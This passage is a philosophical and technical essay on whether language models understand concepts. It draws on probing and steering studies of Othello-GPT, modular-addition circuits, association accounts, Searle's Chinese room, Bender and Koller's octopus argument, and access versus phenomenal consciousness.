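The argument that a model understands bridges starts with a weaker claim, that some pattern in its activations represents them. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. The activations must carry information about a property, the model must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

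A probe can test for information. If $Z$ is the property, $h$ the activation, $H$ uncertainty in bits and $L$ the probe's average loss, then

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\ge\; H(Z) - L$$

If half of a set of texts are about bridges, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given text is. A probe that predicts this from the model's activations with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about the topic. But carrying information isn't enough to show that the model understands the concept. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that tree rings carry information about a tree's age without representing it to anyone.

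Researchers can test whether a model uses its information about a property by removing only that information and checking whether the output gets worse. To test whether the model misrepresents the property, they look for an edit that improves the output. Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If this is because the model represents "waltzes" as a verb, pushing the activation towards "noun" should correct the judgement.

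Philosophers disagree about the misrepresentation criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that a misrepresentation doesn't explain anything by itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) finds a use for it in networks that follow a rule almost perfectly. If a network nearly always detects whether two faces have the same expression, we can say it misrepresents the exceptions, and this may explain its wrong answers.

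Harding's criteria are for representation, which requires less than understanding. A thermostat arguably meets all three for temperature, and a candle held next to it can make it misread the room's temperature. The argument for understanding therefore uses a stricter standard, by which an internal state functions as a concept if it responds to the same thing in many forms, is used in many tasks, and, when altered, changes the model's conclusions to match. In 2022, *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* tested networks against criteria based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of concepts. The networks met several of the criteria but failed those involving causation. The spider and France swaps in Claude provide a kind of causal evidence that was scarce at the time.

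### Three kinds of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections. In their account, conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and can keep those facts up to date. Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule that produces them.

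Their main example of a rule is a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock. It first memorised its training examples and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. In simplified form, its score for the answer $c$ to $a + b$ is

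$$s_c = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where the sum runs over five frequencies $k$. For 55 + 71, the answer 13 makes $a+b-c$ equal to 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns, every cosine is 1 and the score is 5. Every other answer scores less. A memorised list of sums could not give the answers to sums missing from it.

Beckmann and Queloz base their case for conceptual understanding partly on Golden Gate Claude, which they take as evidence that the model uses the bridge feature to produce its output. That conclusion seems too strong, because the demonstration ran with the feature far above its normal range. The evidence is much better for their example of state-of-the-world understanding, a model that plays a board game.

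### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can alter much of the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move, such as "C5", was one token, and the model never saw the board or the rules. On new games, its most likely next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the games that open with C5, which make up a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

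They then trained probes to read the state of each square (empty, black or white) from the activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained model.

Li and colleagues edited this internal board to test whether the model used it. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. Later layers partly undid the change, so the researchers repeated the edit in each of the last few layers. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors the illegal moves the predictions included and the legal moves they left out. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06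 with the edit and 2.59 without it. The model could not have learned the right moves for those boards by seeing them in training.

The hidden layer in the probes left a doubt, which *Agentic Large Language Models* also raises: the probe might have worked out the board itself from simpler information. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed it by asking whether each disc was "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $\tau$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

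$$\text{colour} = \tau\, m$$

A linear probe can only add up its inputs, so it can't compute this product. That explains why linear probes failed to classify squares as black or white, even though the model represented the board in a simple form. When they classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", they were right up to 99.6% of the time.

Nanda and colleagues could therefore edit the board by ordinary steering. Adding a multiple of the "mine" direction for a square at every layer changed the disc there from "yours" to "mine". The model's predicted moves then had an average of 0.10 errors when judged against the edited board. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors. By Harding's criteria, the activations carry information about the board and the model uses it. The edits also made the activations misrepresent the real board, and the model made the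 mistakes in play that a false board would be expected to cause.

Beckmann and Queloz discuss an objection to calling this understanding. A climate model contains jet streams, in the sense that someone who knows what to look for can find them in its numbers, but nobody would say that it understands them. They reply that the board inside Othello-GPT is easy to read, that its directions are arranged somewhat like the squares of a real board, and that editing it changes the model's moves. The arrangement is weak evidence, since Li and colleagues found a jumbled version of it even in an untrained model. The edits are much better evidence of representation, but they don't fully answer the objection, because moving a jet stream inside a climate model would also change the weather to match.

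### How complete is the internal board?

Later work has confirmed that the model represents the board internally but found that it relies on this representation less than the edits suggest. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) examined how much of the board one could guess without working out which discs change colour. The evidence for an internal board remained strongest when the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours".

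Nanda and colleagues expected the model to work out the board first and the legal moves afterwards. But from about the middle of the game, it often got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the full board right. When few squares are empty, shortcuts may be enough to find the legal moves. Edits to the model's representation of the board still worked nearly as well late in the game, with 0.112 errors, which shows that the model was still using the board. Beckmann and Queloz describe further shortcuts, such as "clock neurons" that make moves to the edge more likely as the game goes on.

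Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1% by move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate, which counts only the model's top choice. They also describe an earlier finding that a version trained on championship games can accept a move after one sequence of moves and reject it after another that leads to the same board. When researchers replaced even a small share of that version's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

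The most serious doubts come from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They fine-tuned models on small new tasks that depend only on the state of the board, such as predicting a random label of 0 or 1 assigned to each board. A model that relies on the state of the board should treat two sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same board and distinguish them when they don't. Othello models did this only weakly. They tended to group boards by their legal next moves instead, so they could treat two different boards alike if both had the same legal moves.

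The same test gave a similar result in physics. A transformer that predicted the orbits of planets accurately did badly when fine-tuned to predict the forces on them, and its predictions implied a law of gravity that made no sense.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) offers an explanation. Training directly rewards a model for representing squares that affect the next legal moves. The model represents other squares only as a side effect, because they may matter for later moves or because the same parts of the network handle both kinds of squares. Othello-GPT therefore does represent the board, and this representation affects its output, but it mainly serves to predict legal next moves. A bridge direction could be similarly limited, and tests on a single kind of question wouldn't reveal this.

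Large language models also mix good mechanisms with bad ones, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". In their example, models have a mechanism for checking whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible can overwhelm it. The models more readily accept a valid argument about apples and fruit than an equally valid one about apples and institutions. People use shortcuts too, so this doesn't rule out understanding. But an edit that redirects one inference shows only that a suitable mechanism exists, not that the model relies on it elsewhere.

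### Could it all be word associations?

A sceptic can say that a direction for "bridge" carries only associations, which make words like "river", "toll" and "San Francisco" more likely. This account predicts Golden Gate Claude's behaviour, so that behaviour isn't evidence against it. Changing the topic of a text is therefore weak evidence of understanding.

Redirecting an inference is better evidence, but a slightly richer association account can explain some of those results too. Suppose the score of each possible answer $w$ is the sum of its association with the concept and its association with the question:

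$$s_w = A(w, \text{concept}) + B(w, \text{question})$$

In a simple example, a question about the number of legs adds 2 points each to "4", "6" and "8". "Spider" adds 1 point each to "8" and "web", while "ant" adds 1 each to "6" and "colony". The top answer is then "8" for the spider and "6" for the ant, without any step that could be called reasoning. Models recall some facts this way. According to Beckmann and Queloz, when Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway promotes sports in general and another promotes basketball.

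Here is how the two versions of the account do on the main results:

| Result | Association with a topic | Two associations added up |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude brings up the bridge | Predicted | Predicted |
| Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes 8 to 6 | Not predicted | Predicted |
| One edit to "France" changes the capital, language and continent | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes answers but not the language of the text | Not predicted | Partly predicted |
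| Editing a disc changes which Othello moves are legal | Not predicted | Not predicted |

The language swap is hard to explain on either view. Dehaene and Naccache mention that it changed "peseta" to "franc" when the model had to name the old currency. If the direction only promoted French words, the model should also have used some when it continued the Spanish passage, but it kept writing in Spanish. However, a full concept of the passage's language should also affect which language the model writes in.

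Adding up associations can't produce the rules of Othello. Suppose an opponent's disc next to an empty square adds $a_1$ to the score of moving there, and the player's own disc behind it adds $b_1$. On a second line from the same square, the amounts are $a_2$ and $b_2$. Either line alone makes the move legal, so if legal moves are those that score above some threshold $\theta$,

$$a_1 + b_1 > \theta, \qquad a_2 + b_2 > \theta$$

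But two opponent's discs with nothing behind them don't make the move legal, and neither do two of the player's own discs with gaps in front of them:

$$a_1 + a_2 \le \theta, \qquad b_1 + b_2 \le \theta$$

The first two conditions require the sum of all four amounts to be above $2\theta$, and the other two require it to be at or below $2\theta$. No numbers satisfy all four conditions, so the model must combine the squares in some other way.

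A similar test would work for bridges. An experimenter could ask whether a very tall ship can sail past a low river crossing, and whether drivers on the crossing can see the water. The answers are no and yes for a bridge, and the reverse for a tunnel. If the concept only added a fixed amount to the log-odds of "yes", replacing "bridge" with "tunnel" would shift both answers in the same direction. If the swap correctly reversed both answers over many pairs of new questions, that would be strong evidence that the model uses the concept in inference.

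The sceptic could reply that the model has learned associations with whole combinations of circumstances. This is a fair reply if those combinations occur in the training text. But if the associations also give the right answers for new combinations, it is hard to see how they differ from inference.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle's 1980 objection would apply even to a model that passed all these tests. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with an English rule book for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to compare the characters' shapes and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding any Chinese. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a program only manipulates symbols by their form.

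Steering can't refute Searle's Chinese room argument. We could swap the notes for "bridge" and "tunnel" while Searle is working, and all his answers might change to match, but he still wouldn't know what either character means. The argument is compatible with a symbol system having well-organised internal states, so finding them is no evidence against it.

The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that someone could memorise the rule book and do all the work mentally, and that this person would then be the whole system but still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the person would be running a second system, whose understanding the person doesn't share. Interpretability research supports the defenders a little. We can easily believe that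 a rule book understands nothing if we picture it as a long list of questions and answers, but less easily if it contains something like Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. This weakens the intuition that the system understands nothing, but doesn't prove that it understands.

### Form without meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a different argument in 2020 in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, because its training data contains only one side of that relation.

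In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It does well at small talk. But when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

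Today's language models can give advice about bears, but their training text contains far more about bears than the cable carried in the octopus thought experiment. Othello-GPT is a fairer test because it learned only from move sequences and still developed a usable internal representation of the board. If the argument meant that a model can't learn the structure of what symbols describe from the symbols alone, this result would refute it.

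Bender and Koller's claim about reference still holds, however. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) lists "bridge principles" that connect the model to the game, including the convention that links each move token to a square. People supply that convention. Reflecting the board along its main diagonal turns C5 into E3 but leaves the set of legal games the same, so random games contain no information about which of the two squares "C5" refers to. Steering doesn't provide that information either, because every edit works equally well under both readings.

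The best reply is that language has far fewer such symmetries than Othello. The many relations among words for places, materials and events might leave only one reasonable way to match those words to the world. The people who wrote the training text had also encountered real bridges, so a model's use of "bridge" is indirectly caused by real bridges, much as most people's use of "electron" depends on physicists. The strict form of the argument doesn't apply to models that also train on images, since Bender and Koller allow that other kinds of data could teach meaning.

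In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Quentin Ruyant doubts that even accurate text from a language model represents the world. Ruyant argues that a model represents a class of appropriate language defined by its makers, and that people mostly use it to generate fictitious examples of that class. On this view, a steered answer about tunnels is a different example of suitable text, whether or not it is true. The steering experiments so far fit both Ruyant's view and the opposite one, because they change the model and then look at its text. To test the connection to the world, an experiment would also have to change the world, for instance by closing a bridge shown to the model through a camera and checking whether the model's internal state changes to match.

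### Conscious grasp

Some people would say that a system understands a bridge only if it is aware of thinking about one. In *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs* (2026), Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish two kinds of consciousness that this awareness can involve. A state is access conscious if a system can use it freely in reasoning, action and reports. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in that state.

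Steering can provide evidence about whether a representation is accessible to a model. Butlin and colleagues think the J-space experiments strongly support the claim that some representations in Claude have this status. They are less sure that these representations form a single workspace, because each could become available through its own mechanism. The concept-injection results add some evidence that models can report on such states, though not reliably.

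Whether this matters for phenomenal consciousness depends on whether consciousness is anything more than access. Dehaene and Naccache hold that it isn't. Others follow the philosopher Ned Block, who argued in 1995 that people might have experiences they can't report. If they do, a report is an imperfect sign of experience even in people, who resemble one another. Butlin and colleagues remain very uncertain about phenomenal consciousness in language models, which differ from people in many ways that could matter.
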